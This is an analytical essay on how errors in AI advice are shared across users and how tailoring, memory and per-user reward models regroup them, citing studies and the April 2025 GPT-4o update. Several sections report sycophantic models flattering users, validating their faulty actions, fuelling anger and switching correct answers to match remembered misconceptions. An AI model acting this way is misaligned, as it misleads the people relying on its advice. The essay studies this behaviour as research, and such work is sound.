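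The fault resembles ranking careers by income. The algorithm could predict every patient's costs correctly and still direct help to the wrong people, because it used cost as a proxy for illness. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* concludes more broadly that convenient proxies that seem to work well can be an important source of bias in many settings. Facts about patients exposed this bias only when researchers compared many people's scores with separate evidence of illness. A patient who knew only her own score and diagnoses would have had little chance of noticing it.

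The case is strong evidence that individual scores can be wrong for a single reason. The shared fault caused harm because it affected some patients much more than others. If help goes to the patients with the highest scores, an equal error in every score doesn't change the ranking, so the same people get help.

### What Anthropic writes about repeated errors

At least one developer, Anthropic, has written about mistakes that recur across conversations. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It attributes most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, to limited knowledge of themselves, the world or the context, or to a lack of wisdom in acting on good values and knowledge. These causes nearly match the three sources of shared error, if a wrong picture of the user counts as limited knowledge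 of the context.

The document also warns that because Claude operates at scale, its errors can be "duplicated across conversations" in ways that may be more consequential or harder to correct. Anthropic gives this as one reason for Claude to be cautious about acting on its own initiative, for example when it finds apparent evidence of fraud. The warning shows that a developer takes the problem seriously, but it isn't specifically about advice and includes no estimate of how often errors recur.

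Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask how best to respond to all of them, so that its replies are more like policies than individual choices. The examples mostly concern possible misuse, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but the same reasoning applies when people ask for advice without saying much about themselves. If the model is wrong about who the 1,000 people are, it chooses the wrong policy for all of them. Personal details narrow the group to people who would send that message with those details, but the reply is still a policy for a group.

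Anthropic also writes that training Claude on quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. In its example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn to care more about covering itself than about meeting the user's needs. Its advice about work or health could then become too defensive as well. Anthropic describes this as a risk and doesn't report that it happened, but it is a plausible way for one fault to spread to topics the developer never had in mind.

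### One fault, unequal errors

None of this shows that everyone's error is the same. A fault present in every conversation can have large effects on some users and none on others.

In the visa example, the model gave every user an application date that was three months too late, because it put the processing time at three months instead of six. If users instead ask whether they still have time to get the visa before they leave, the same error affects only some of them. The model correctly answers no to people leaving in less than three months and yes to people leaving in more than six. It wrongly answers yes to people leaving in three to six months, who make up a quarter of users if departures are spread evenly over the next year.

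The same false belief produces equal errors for one question and very unequal errors for another. The unequal errors still aren't independent, because all the wrong answers are too optimistic and people with similar dates get similar errors. If someone who leaves in five months learns that the model gave a wrong answer to another person with a similar date, she has reason to worry about her own, though someone who leaves in eleven months does not.

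The experiments on census data also suggest that shared failures can concentrate on particular people. Bommasani and colleagues consistently found more overlap when they followed individuals than when they compared racial groups. The ratio for racial groups stayed near 1, as it would if failures were independent. An auditor who compared only racial groups could have missed the people whom several models failed.

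A false belief that affects users unequally also complicates the split between shared and user-specific error. In the second visa example, a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, so the average error, c, is 0.25. Subtracting c from each person's error leaves 0.75 for people with wrong answers and −0.25 for everyone else. These remainders count as user-specific, although one false belief caused them all. They are uncorrelated for two users drawn at random, but identical for two people who both leave in five months.

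The same fault can push users in opposite directions. A model that ranks careers by income may tell a contented teacher to leave her job and a miserable lawyer to stay in his. Across all users, it might recommend a career change about as often as it should, but the teacher and the lawyer would both get bad advice because of the same fault.

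## The case that tailoring regroups mistakes by user type and opinion

The adviser's errors about the contented teacher and the miserable lawyer cancel out. But the next contented teacher who asks will probably get the same answer as the first, so the errors about the two teachers are hardly independent.

On the third view, tailoring normally regroups mistakes by user type or opinion. Opinions need a separate formula because errors that vary with users' opinions can be uncorrelated and still have a single cause.

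### Errors shared within a group

For types of user, the earlier formula needs one more term:

eᵢ = c + g(group of i) + uᵢ

The group error g is the same for everyone in a group but differs between groups. Suppose a model advises a million savers how much to hold in shares, and the error in each recommendation has a standard deviation of 20 points, or a variance of 400. Before tailoring, half the variance comes from c and half from u. Tailoring sorts the savers into 50 equal groups and turns nearly all of the shared error into group errors that are independent of one another. The variances of c, g and u are now 4, 196 and 200.

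| | Before tailoring | After tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two users in the same group | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between two users in different groups | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Correlation between two users drawn at random | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Effective number of independent errors, all 1,000,000 users | 2 | 50 |
| Effective number of independent errors, 20,000 users in one group | 2 | 2 |

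Across the whole population, the standard deviation of the average error falls from 14 points to less than 3, which is a big improvement. But nothing has changed within each group. Two retired nurses who compare answers are as likely as before to agree on the same mistake. An auditor who compared random pairs of users would miss this, because only one pair in 50 comes from the same group.

The auditor could look at each group separately, but she would have to know which groups the model uses. These may not be the ones she would think of, just as comparing racial groups missed most of the overlap in the census experiments.

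### Guessing people's values from a profile

These numbers are invented. The most detailed evidence that models do treat people as types comes from a study of value prediction, *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1,000 anonymous respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey that asks, for example, how important friends are or whether competition is harmful. They put 55 of its multiple-choice questions, five from each of 11 topics, to seven models under three conditions.

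In the first condition, the model had no information about the respondent and answered from its own general perspective. In the second, it received a profile with the respondent's age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status. In the third, instead of the profile, it received a conversation of at most five turns about careers or investments. GPT-5 wrote the user's side of each conversation from the same profile.

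The researchers measured accuracy by correlating the model's 55 answers with the respondent's own and averaging over respondents. To test whether the model was describing the person or the group, they took the median answer to each question within a group, such as people with the same level of education, as the group's centre. They then counted how often the model's answers were closer to that centre than the respondent's own. As a human baseline, they replaced the model's answers with those of another random group member, whose answers were closer to the centre than the respondent's about 50% of the time.

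| Model | Accuracy without profile | Accuracy with profile | Closer to the centre than the user, with profile | Closer to the centre than the user, with conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
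| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate, and all five gave answers closer to the group's centre than the human baseline. To check whether this depended on the actual groups, the researchers shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the percentage each time. For those five models, the real percentage was higher than 95% of the shuffled ones on all six attributes. Qwen2.5-7B passed this test on three attributes and Llama-3.1-8B on one.

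Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gains in accuracy come from replacing the individual with a demographic prototype. In both the Llama and the Qwen family, the larger model did this more than the smaller one. Conversations reduced the pull towards the centre in all seven models, but by very different amounts. When the researchers cut the career conversations to one or three turns, GPT-5.1 stayed above 80%. With all five turns, it dropped to 24%, while Qwen2.5-72B was still at 73%.

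### Close to the centre, or wrong about it

The human baseline makes these percentages look worse than they are. Suppose the answers in a group average 5 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2, and a model is given only the group a person belongs to. Its best prediction is 5 for everyone, with an expected squared error of 4. Over 55 questions, such predictions would be closer to the centre than almost every real person's answers, so the model would score nearly 100%. It could lower its score to the human baseline by answering like a random member of the group, but that would double its expected squared error to 8.

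Better information wouldn't change this much. Even if a model could predict half of the variation within the group, its guesses would vary less than people's real answers, and over many questions they would still be closer to the centre for almost everyone. We should therefore expect a high percentage from a good guesser with limited information. The shuffling test can't distinguish the two explanations either, since a good guesser would also use the real groups.

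Zhong and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate with profiles and still moved towards the centre for 69.4% of users, which they argue rules out accuracy-seeking as the cause. The result does show that a model can stereotype people without becoming more accurate. But a small model might also attempt a best guess and get it wrong, and we can infer little from its failure about the five models that improved.

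The results for conversations are also less encouraging than they look. GPT-5.1's answers moved away from the group's centre, but its accuracy fell from 0.613 to 0.539 after career conversations and to 0.574 after investment conversations. All five models that had gained from profiles were less accurate with either kind of conversation. This isn't surprising, because GPT-5 wrote the conversations from the profiles alone and invented any further personal detail. The instructions also differed, as only the conversation condition asked the model to adopt the user's perspective. With 80 real conversations, the answers of three of the four models tested moved further from the group centres, but that distance can't show whether they fitted the real people any better.

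More importantly for the third view, the model makes a group error only if it is wrong about what is right for the group on average. If retired savers should hold 40% in shares on average and the model recommends 40% to all of them, its advice is wrong for nearly every one, but the errors cancel within the group and g is zero.

A less prominent measure in the study compares the distances between groups in the models' answers with the distances between the same groups of real people. When given profiles, five of the seven models exaggerated the differences, by a factor of 1.46 for Qwen2.5-72B and 1.77 for QwQ-32B. At a factor of 1.46, two groups that are really 10 points apart end up 14.6 points apart. If the midpoint is right, the model is 2.3 points too high for one group and 2.3 too low for the other. These group errors run in opposite directions, as the third view predicts. But GPT-5.1,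 which had the second-highest percentage in the table, didn't exaggerate the differences (its factor was 0.95). So some models probably do regroup errors by user type, but the headline percentages are a poor guide to which ones.

A wrong guess about someone's values does harm only once the model bases advice on it. "How much personal data changes a model's predictions and choices" returns to reliance on demographics in simulated individuals, and "Shared and individual errors in AI financial advice" covers an experiment with gender labels.

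### Errors that follow the user's opinion

Write vᵢ for user i's own view of the best advice, and k for how far a sycophantic model moves its advice towards that view, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If the model would otherwise be right, then

eᵢ = k(vᵢ − θᵢ)

Suppose half of all savers think they should hold 20 points more in shares than is best for them, and the other half 20 points less. With k = 0.5, the errors in their advice are +10 and −10 points. These errors all have one cause, and a developer could remove them by setting k to 0. But the adviser looks ideal by the measures used so far, because the average error is zero and the errors are uncorrelated across savers. Knowing one saver's error doesn't help predict whether the next saver's will be too high or too low.

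The errors here are uncorrelated but not independent. A regulator who knows only that k is either 0.2 or 0.8 knows that the errors are either ±4 or ±16. Once she sees a single error of +16, she knows that everyone else's advice is also off by 16 points, in one direction or the other. If the harm depends on the size of the error, the harm per person is the same for a million users as for one, so having more users doesn't protect against a bad model.

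Errors become correlated again when many users share a misconception. In the table, k has the same two possible values, each equally likely, and only the number of savers who aim too high varies.

| Savers whose own view is 20 points too high (the rest are 20 too low) | Average error if k = 0.2 | Average error if k = 0.8 | Error correlation ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +2.4 | +9.6 | 0.13 |
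| 100% | +4 | +16 | 1 |

People in the same family or profession, or who watch the same news channel, often share misconceptions. A sycophantic model that agreed with each of them would then produce something like the group errors above, even without using any demographic information.

Whether errors that follow users' opinions cancel out can also depend on what we measure. Suppose a husband and wife separately ask a chatbot about the same quarrel, each convinced the other was to blame, and the chatbot agrees with both. If we measure the husband's share of the blame, one answer is too low and the other too high, and the average is about right. If we measure how right the user was, both answers are too high. The second measure seems more useful here, because neither spouse will apologize if both believe the chatbot.

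### Advice that takes the user's side

People do get this kind of advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 models with human judgements on 11,587 requests for advice, descriptions of conflicts and statements about harmful actions. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

The study tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them on average. O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, a news report on the study, describes someone who left rubbish hanging on a branch because a park had no bins. ChatGPT blamed the park and called the person "commendable"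 for looking for a bin. A reader on Reddit replied that the park has no bins because visitors are meant to take their rubbish home.

The 51% alone doesn't prove that the models favour the user. Readers had judged every user in this set to be in the wrong, so the only mistake a model could make was to clear the user. Deciding at random would also have cleared half of them, but it would have condemned half of any users who were in the right. The general requests for advice are better evidence. Human respondents endorsed the user's actions in 39% of these, so the models could have erred in either direction, and on average they endorsed the user's actions more often than the humans did.

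Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. People given a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right, and were about 10% less willing to make amends, than people given one that didn't take their side. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people only imagined the conflict and read a single reply. The experiments had no neutral version, so some of the difference may come from disapproval rather than flattery. All the participants were based in the United States.

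This experiment comes close to the case that worries sceptics of tailoring. Each participant brought a different quarrel and had a different conversation, yet sycophancy made participants more certain, on average, that they were in the right. Sycophantic errors about shares might cancel out across users with opposing views, but most people presumably favour their own side in a quarrel, so here sycophancy produces a shared error.

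Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher, depending on the experiment, and said they were more likely to come back for advice on similar questions. A developer who trains a model on its users' ratings could therefore raise k for everyone without meaning to.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI seems to have done just that. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

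OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to make ChatGPT more sycophantic. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. During this stage of training, the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably contributed because it can favour agreeable answers.

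OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. The update's bad advice varied with the user. An anxious user would have found support for her doubts, and an angry one for his anger. But the errors arrived together with one change to the shared model, and OpenAI removed their cause by undoing that change. The episode is a clear example of errors that differ in content but have a common cause. How much advice went wrong is unknown, since neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a figure.

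The episode also shows that such a fault can easily get past the usual checks. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update. A user who saw only her own conversations had little evidence of the fault either, because agreement doesn't look like an error to the person who holds the opinion.

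In response, OpenAI promised more personalization, including a choice of several default personalities, because a single default can't suit everyone. In the formula, this would let each user choose a k. People who dislike flattery could avoid it, but if the participants in the *Science* study are typical, many others would choose a personality that agrees with them.

### Whether memory makes a model more agreeable

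Tailoring could also raise k more directly, because a model that remembers a user has more of that user's opinions to agree with. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Researchers have since tested for such an effect in several ways.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten scenarios based on Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that didn't even hint at a fault. With no information about the user, the models gave such replies 30 to 73% of the time. Adding a memory profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate by 45 percentage points for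 Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1.

Jain and colleagues found no significant link between how well models understood people and how much they flattered them. Some models became more agreeable even after long conversations that had nothing to do with the student, and Llama 4 Scout's increase was 15 points. This looks more like a rise in c, a general leniency, than an error that follows each user's opinion. The leniency seems to set in once a model has a profile or just a lot of text to read.

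Political explanations gave a different result. The students rated how closely the models' explanations of policy matched their own politics, and giving the models the conversation history made no significant difference on average. The match improved only where a model had correctly worked out the student's views. We would expect this pattern from the formula with vᵢ, although a political explanation that suits its reader isn't necessarily wrong.

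In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) used questions with accepted answers on science, medicine and everyday morality. They simulated an earlier conversation in which the user expressed a misconception, then asked the question and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the one that fitted the misconception. GPT-5.2 switched on 5.7% of the moral questions when it could see the whole earlier conversation. When it had only the notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from the conversation, the rate was 18.1% with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On the science and medicine questions, the rate was 1.1% with the whole conversation and at most 3.7% with the notes.

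The researchers mostly blame the extraction of notes, which tends to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. With Mem0, an objection from the assistant at the time made almost no difference, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user had taken the claim back. So vᵢ in the formula is the opinion in the notes, which the user may no longer hold. Bensal and colleagues saw the increase in all five models they tested, so two companies that use different models but the same memory system could still share this source of error.

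The same mechanism can help users who are right. When the stored belief was correct and the model's first answer was wrong, the memory systems led models to the right answer in 72 to 87% of cases on the moral questions and 38 to 43% on the others. A model that defers to its users repeats their mistakes but also makes fewer of its own. The experiment can't show which happens more often in ordinary use, because the researchers planted the beliefs.

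Other results conflict with these findings. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that on factual questions, personalization didn't systematically make models more sycophantic. The models changed their answers when users challenged them, regardless of who the user was. When people asked for personal advice, personalized models were more emotionally supportive but also more willing to question how the user had framed the problem. In debates, they gave in to the user more. On moral dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, personalization made the models warmer but no less independent, which is hard to reconcile with the large increases in sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found for three of their models. The two teams measured sycophancy differently, which may explain part of the conflict. GPT 5.1 showed no significant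 change, which also suggests that the effect depends on how a developer trains the model, and that memory needn't make advice more sycophantic.

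## Which shared errors tailoring can remove, and which it leaves

Tailoring removes a shared error when the user supplies a fact that the model would otherwise guess. When the borrower mentions that her loan costs 19% a year, that figure replaces the model's guess about a typical loan. The nurse's visa date is three months too late because the model's mistaken estimate of visa times goes into the answer whatever the user tells it. The hopeful view generalizes from cases like the borrower's and the opposing view from cases like the nurse's, and each is right about its own example.

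### The same fault in two places

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose savers ask what percentage of their savings to hold in shares. The best advice θᵢ differs between savers, with mean μ and variance τ² = 100, or a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The model has a fault c that is the same for every user. Across the models that developers might have built, c has mean zero and variance 25.

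A model with no information about individual savers recommends μ + c to all of them. Its error for saver i is c + (μ − θᵢ), and the mean squared error is 25 + 100 = 125. Two savers' errors share only c, so the error correlation ρ is 25/125 = 0.20.

Now suppose the savers describe themselves to the model. Let sᵢ be the model's estimate of θᵢ from saver i's details alone, which equals θᵢ plus random noise that is independent across savers. The model gives sᵢ a weight w between 0 and 1, and the default a weight of 1 − w. (Castro and colleagues used w for the weight on the default.) If the noise has a variance of 33.3, Bayes' rule gives w = 100/(100 + 33.3) = 0.75.

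In Case A, the fault is in the prior about users. Perhaps the model assumes that its typical user is closer to retirement than she really is, so it starts from too low a figure:

advice = (1 − w)(μ + c) + w·sᵢ

In Case B, the model starts from the right average but adds the fault after it has taken the saver's details into account. It may have a false belief about the world, such as too low an estimate of future returns on shares, or a wrong value assumption, such as giving no weight to sleepless nights:

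advice = c + (1 − w)μ + w·sᵢ

Subtracting θᵢ gives the errors. In both cases, the user-specific part is (1 − w)(μ − θᵢ) plus w times the noise, and at w = 0.75 its variance is 6.25 + 18.75 = 25. The shared part is (1 − w)c in Case A, with a variance of 1.6 at the same weight, and c in Case B, with a variance of 25. The table adds two other weights. Each row assumes that the model follows Bayes' rule, so a higher weight means that the savers' details are more informative.

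| Weight on the saver's details | Mean squared error, fault in the prior (A) | ρ, fault in the prior (A) | Mean squared error, fault added afterwards (B) | ρ, fault added afterwards (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 0.20 | 125 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 56.3 | 0.11 | 75 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 26.6 | 0.06 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10.3 | 0.02 | 35 | 0.71 |

With generic advice, the location of the fault makes no difference. Tailoring makes errors smaller in both cases, but it makes them less correlated in Case A, as the hopeful view predicts, and more correlated in Case B.

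The tailoring in Case B removed three quarters of the variance that came from mismatches between individual savers and the average, which cut the mean squared error from 125 to 50. It did not change c, so c's share of that error rose from a fifth to half. The advice is more accurate on average, but the remaining errors are more alike across savers. If a saver learns that her friend's advice was 10 points too low, her best linear guess is that her own was 5 points too low. With generic advice, the guess would have been 2 points.

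A rise in ρ is therefore not a reason to reject tailoring, since adding random noise would lower ρ without improving the advice. The shared part of the error is more useful to track. With generic advice, the average error over a million savers has a standard deviation of 5 points. Tailoring reduces this to about 1.3 points in Case A but leaves it at 5 in Case B. The shared error that remains in Case B matters to a pension system even if most savers are better off with tailoring.

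Real models presumably have both kinds of fault. If the two are unrelated and their variances add up to 25, tailoring at w = 0.75 lowers ρ only if more than 80% of that variance comes from the prior. The general threshold is 1/(2 − w), so it gets harder to meet as the model learns more about its users.

If most people understate their spending, tailoring adds a shared error that generic advice lacks, because the common mistake in their details enters the advice with weight w. Suppose this mistake has a variance of 25 and the model has no other fault. At w = 0.75, the mean squared error still falls from 100 to 39, but ρ rises from 0 to 0.36.

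### Profiles and memory

How far a method of personalization can reduce the shared error depends on which part of this calculation it changes. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalized alignment as making the probability a language model gives each possible next word depend on the user as well as on the words so far. It mentions several ways to do this, including placing instructions before every conversation, retraining on one person's feedback, and looking up her personal information. It explicitly doesn't claim that the user would, on reflection, endorse the result as being in her best interest.

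| Method | What differs between users | What all users still share |
|---|---|---|
| Profile in the prompt | The details that the model reads | The model's beliefs, its value assumption and its way of interpreting details |
| Memory of conversations | The notes or passages that the model retrieves | All of the above, and the rules for storing and retrieving notes |
| Per-user reward model | The weights on a set of features | The features |
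| Feedback from later outcomes | The results that the user reports | The choice of which results to count |

A profile in the prompt mainly makes sᵢ more precise, so it works well against a wrong prior. It can also correct part of a wrong value assumption if the user writes down what she cares about, but it seldom corrects a false belief about the world.

A more precise profile also helps only if the model draws the right conclusions from it, and this can be hard when the profile consists of past choices. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten pairs of answers that a simulated user had ranked, then asked which of two new answers the user would prefer. Neither model did better than chance. The simulated users had peculiar tastes, such as liking or disliking adverbs, and the models date from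 2024, so newer ones may do better with real people. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a method that gives a small model a written summary of the user's preferences. The method predicted the user's choice correctly in 51 to 59% of cases on three benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. With signals this weak, w should be close to 0, and the advice will mostly follow the default.

Memory works like a profile that the system compiles itself. It can supply details the user forgot to repeat, but the system uses the same rules for every user to decide what to keep and what to look up. A flaw in this shared step can affect many people at once, as in the systems that stored a user's claim without the assistant's correction. Training can add another common element. In *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026), a model learns to search a user's history before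 it answers. For every user, the same judge, a version of the language model Qwen2.5, scores the answer from 0 to 2 on each point that matters to that person. The points differ between users, but if the judge scores confident answers too generously, for example, the model learns to be overconfident with everyone.

Conversations do contain some information about the model's mistakes. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model on people's follow-up messages, which may show that an answer was wrong, ignored an instruction or didn't suit the user. In one of its examples, a user complains that he didn't get the yes or no he asked for. He can see that mistake immediately, but the nurse can't complain about her visa date until she has missed her first day at work.

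### Changing the weights on shared features

Per-user reward models seem to go further, because they give the chatbot a different objective for each person. A reward model scores each possible answer, and developers use these scores to train a chatbot or to choose between its answers. Usually one reward model serves everyone. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward model that always favors the more popular answer disappoints the same 49% every time.

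Their remedy, the reward-feature model, gives each user her own scores:

rᵢ(y) = Σₖ bᵢₖ·φₖ(y)

Here y is a possible answer and rᵢ(y) is its score for user i. Each φₖ is a feature of the answer, such as how concise it is, and bᵢₖ is the weight that user i places on it. Σₖ sums the products over all the features. The system works out a new user's weights from her choices between pairs of answers, while the features stay fixed. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same arrangement, except that each user's weights must be positive or zero and add up to 1.

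The limit of this approach follows from the formula. The difference between the scores of two answers, y and y′, is

rᵢ(y) − rᵢ(y′) = Σₖ bᵢₖ·(φₖ(y) − φₖ(y′))

If the two answers match on every feature, each bracket is zero, so the difference is zero whatever the weights are. Suppose a career adviser's features are pay, job security and commuting time. Two jobs match on all three, but one has eight weeks' holiday and the other has two. They get the same score for every user, including a teacher who would give up a lot of pay for free summers. Her feedback can't change this, because the system can only adjust her weights.

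Her feedback may make the recommendations worse if the missing consideration is correlated with a feature the system uses. Suppose jobs with long holidays usually pay less. Whenever the teacher picks the job with the long holiday, she seems to prefer low pay, so the system lowers her weight on pay, perhaps below zero. It then recommends badly paid jobs, some with only two weeks' holiday. Adjusting the weights can make up for the missing information about holidays only to the extent that the features predict holiday length.

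We can write the missing part of the score as gᵢ·m(y), where gᵢ is how much user i values holidays and m(y) is whatever the features can't predict about the holidays of job y. If g averages ḡ over all users, this splits into ḡ·m(y), which is the same for everyone, and (gᵢ − ḡ)·m(y), which varies between users. So when most users value holidays, the adviser underrates the same jobs for most of them. When some users like what is missing and others dislike it, ḡ is near zero, and the adviser underrates a job for some users and overrates it for others, even though the errors have the same cause.

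Barreto and colleagues invented 13 features of answers and simulated users who each liked or disliked each feature. The model had to learn its own features from the users' choices. When it learned them knowing which user had made each choice, and then fitted weights to new users from ten comparisons each, it predicted about 70% of their choices. When it learned the features without distinguishing users, fitting weights afterwards did no better than using one reward model for all. Training on pooled choices had apparently lost the differences between people, and reweighting couldn't recover them.

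People's reactions support the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), some participants preferred the personalized answers almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. The paper suggests that its features may have covered too few attributes.

A longer list of features helps, and some newer systems don't need a fixed list. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a reward model that generates criteria for each user, such as philosophical engagement and breadth of ideas, in addition to general ones such as style and factuality. This avoids the formula's limit, because the system could add "long holidays" as soon as the teacher mentions them. But the same model generates the criteria for all users, and it may well omit the same consideration for everyone who doesn't mention it.

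### How a consideration goes missing

A reward model gets some of its features from the language model it is built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and tried many variations of the question. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". When the researchers trained their own reward models with the same data and settings, the difference reappeared and was surprisingly durable.

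One-word answers are very different from career advice, but this is close to what a variance of c means. Two developers could collect the same feedback from the same people and end up with different value assumptions, each applied to all the users of one model.

A consideration can also go missing because no one gets the chance to choose it. Reward models learn from people's choices between answers that language models have written, so they can't learn whether people prefer a view that none of the answers takes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, there is no way to tell from people's choices which kind they wanted.

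Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how common this is. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and chose one of four answers to each. Three of the answers were written to express different values or a balance between them. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. People's preferences varied widely along two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from security to self-expression. Nearly all the models' English answers fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

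When a model wrote four answers to the same request independently, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases on average, and at least one emphasized security in 30%. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values in a single response, the figures rose to 60% and 53%. So the models could express these values, but usually didn't unless asked for diverse values.

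The researchers also tested whether this affects what a model can learn. They took the prompts and answers from PRISM, an earlier dataset, and had GPT-4o pick the answers that best expressed a given value. Four common methods of adapting a model failed to move it towards that value, even though the answers came from 21 different models. With the more varied answers, all four did better, and the three that retrain the model beat the original in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. This is good evidence that collecting feedback from more people can't restore a view that the answers leave out. Because GPT-4o made the choices, the test doesn't show how much a model would learn from real people's feedback.

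### What two datasets reveal about individuals

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. It is one of two large public datasets that record which person made each choice. The other is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries had 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers from "terrible" to "perfect". PRISM links these ratings to a survey of each person's background and values. Community Alignment has more data per person, with a median of 67 comparisons against 19 in PRISM.

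PRISM suggests that one model for everyone leaves many people dissatisfied. In the US sample, even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown alongside others. Some of this variation is probably chance, since a person may rate similar answers differently on another day. Kirk and colleagues also found that what people called important in the survey was only weakly related to what they valued in conversations, so a profile based on stated preferences would be a rather noisy signal.

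*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses these datasets to learn individual preferences. It splits each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a deviation for that user, then measures how much accuracy is lost when all the deviations are set to zero. On Community Alignment, the full model predicted about 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the standard reward model it started from. Removing the deviations made no measurable difference. The common part, learned from 140 users, also improved predictions for 60 other people by about 3 percentage points. Adjusting it to each new person using five comparisons made predictions about 1 point worse. Individual weights didn't help on PRISM either.

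This is almost the reverse of Case B. The fitted model corrected something in the common part and left the differences between people unchanged. The correction is useful, but it came from retraining what all users share, and a developer could apply it to a model that isn't personalized.

Eldagla and colleagues' result shows that a system can have separate weights for every user and still treat them all alike. They caution that this doesn't mean people want the same things. When they planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data, the method found them, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But real preferences could be weaker than the planted ones, or take a form that the method can't represent. All the features also came from one reward model with 8 billion parameters, so the features may not have captured the differences between people.

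The researchers also found a bug that affects earlier claims of success. In the code that Bose and colleagues released with LoRe, the answers people had rejected contained stray brackets and quotation marks that the chosen ones lacked, so a model could pick the right answer from the punctuation alone. With the bug fixed, accuracy fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the standard reward model.

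High accuracy can also mislead because it may partly reflect widely shared preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can identify which answer suits a particular person, and models given no profile of that person still beat chance. The paper attributes this to overlap between what the individual wants and what nearly everyone wants.

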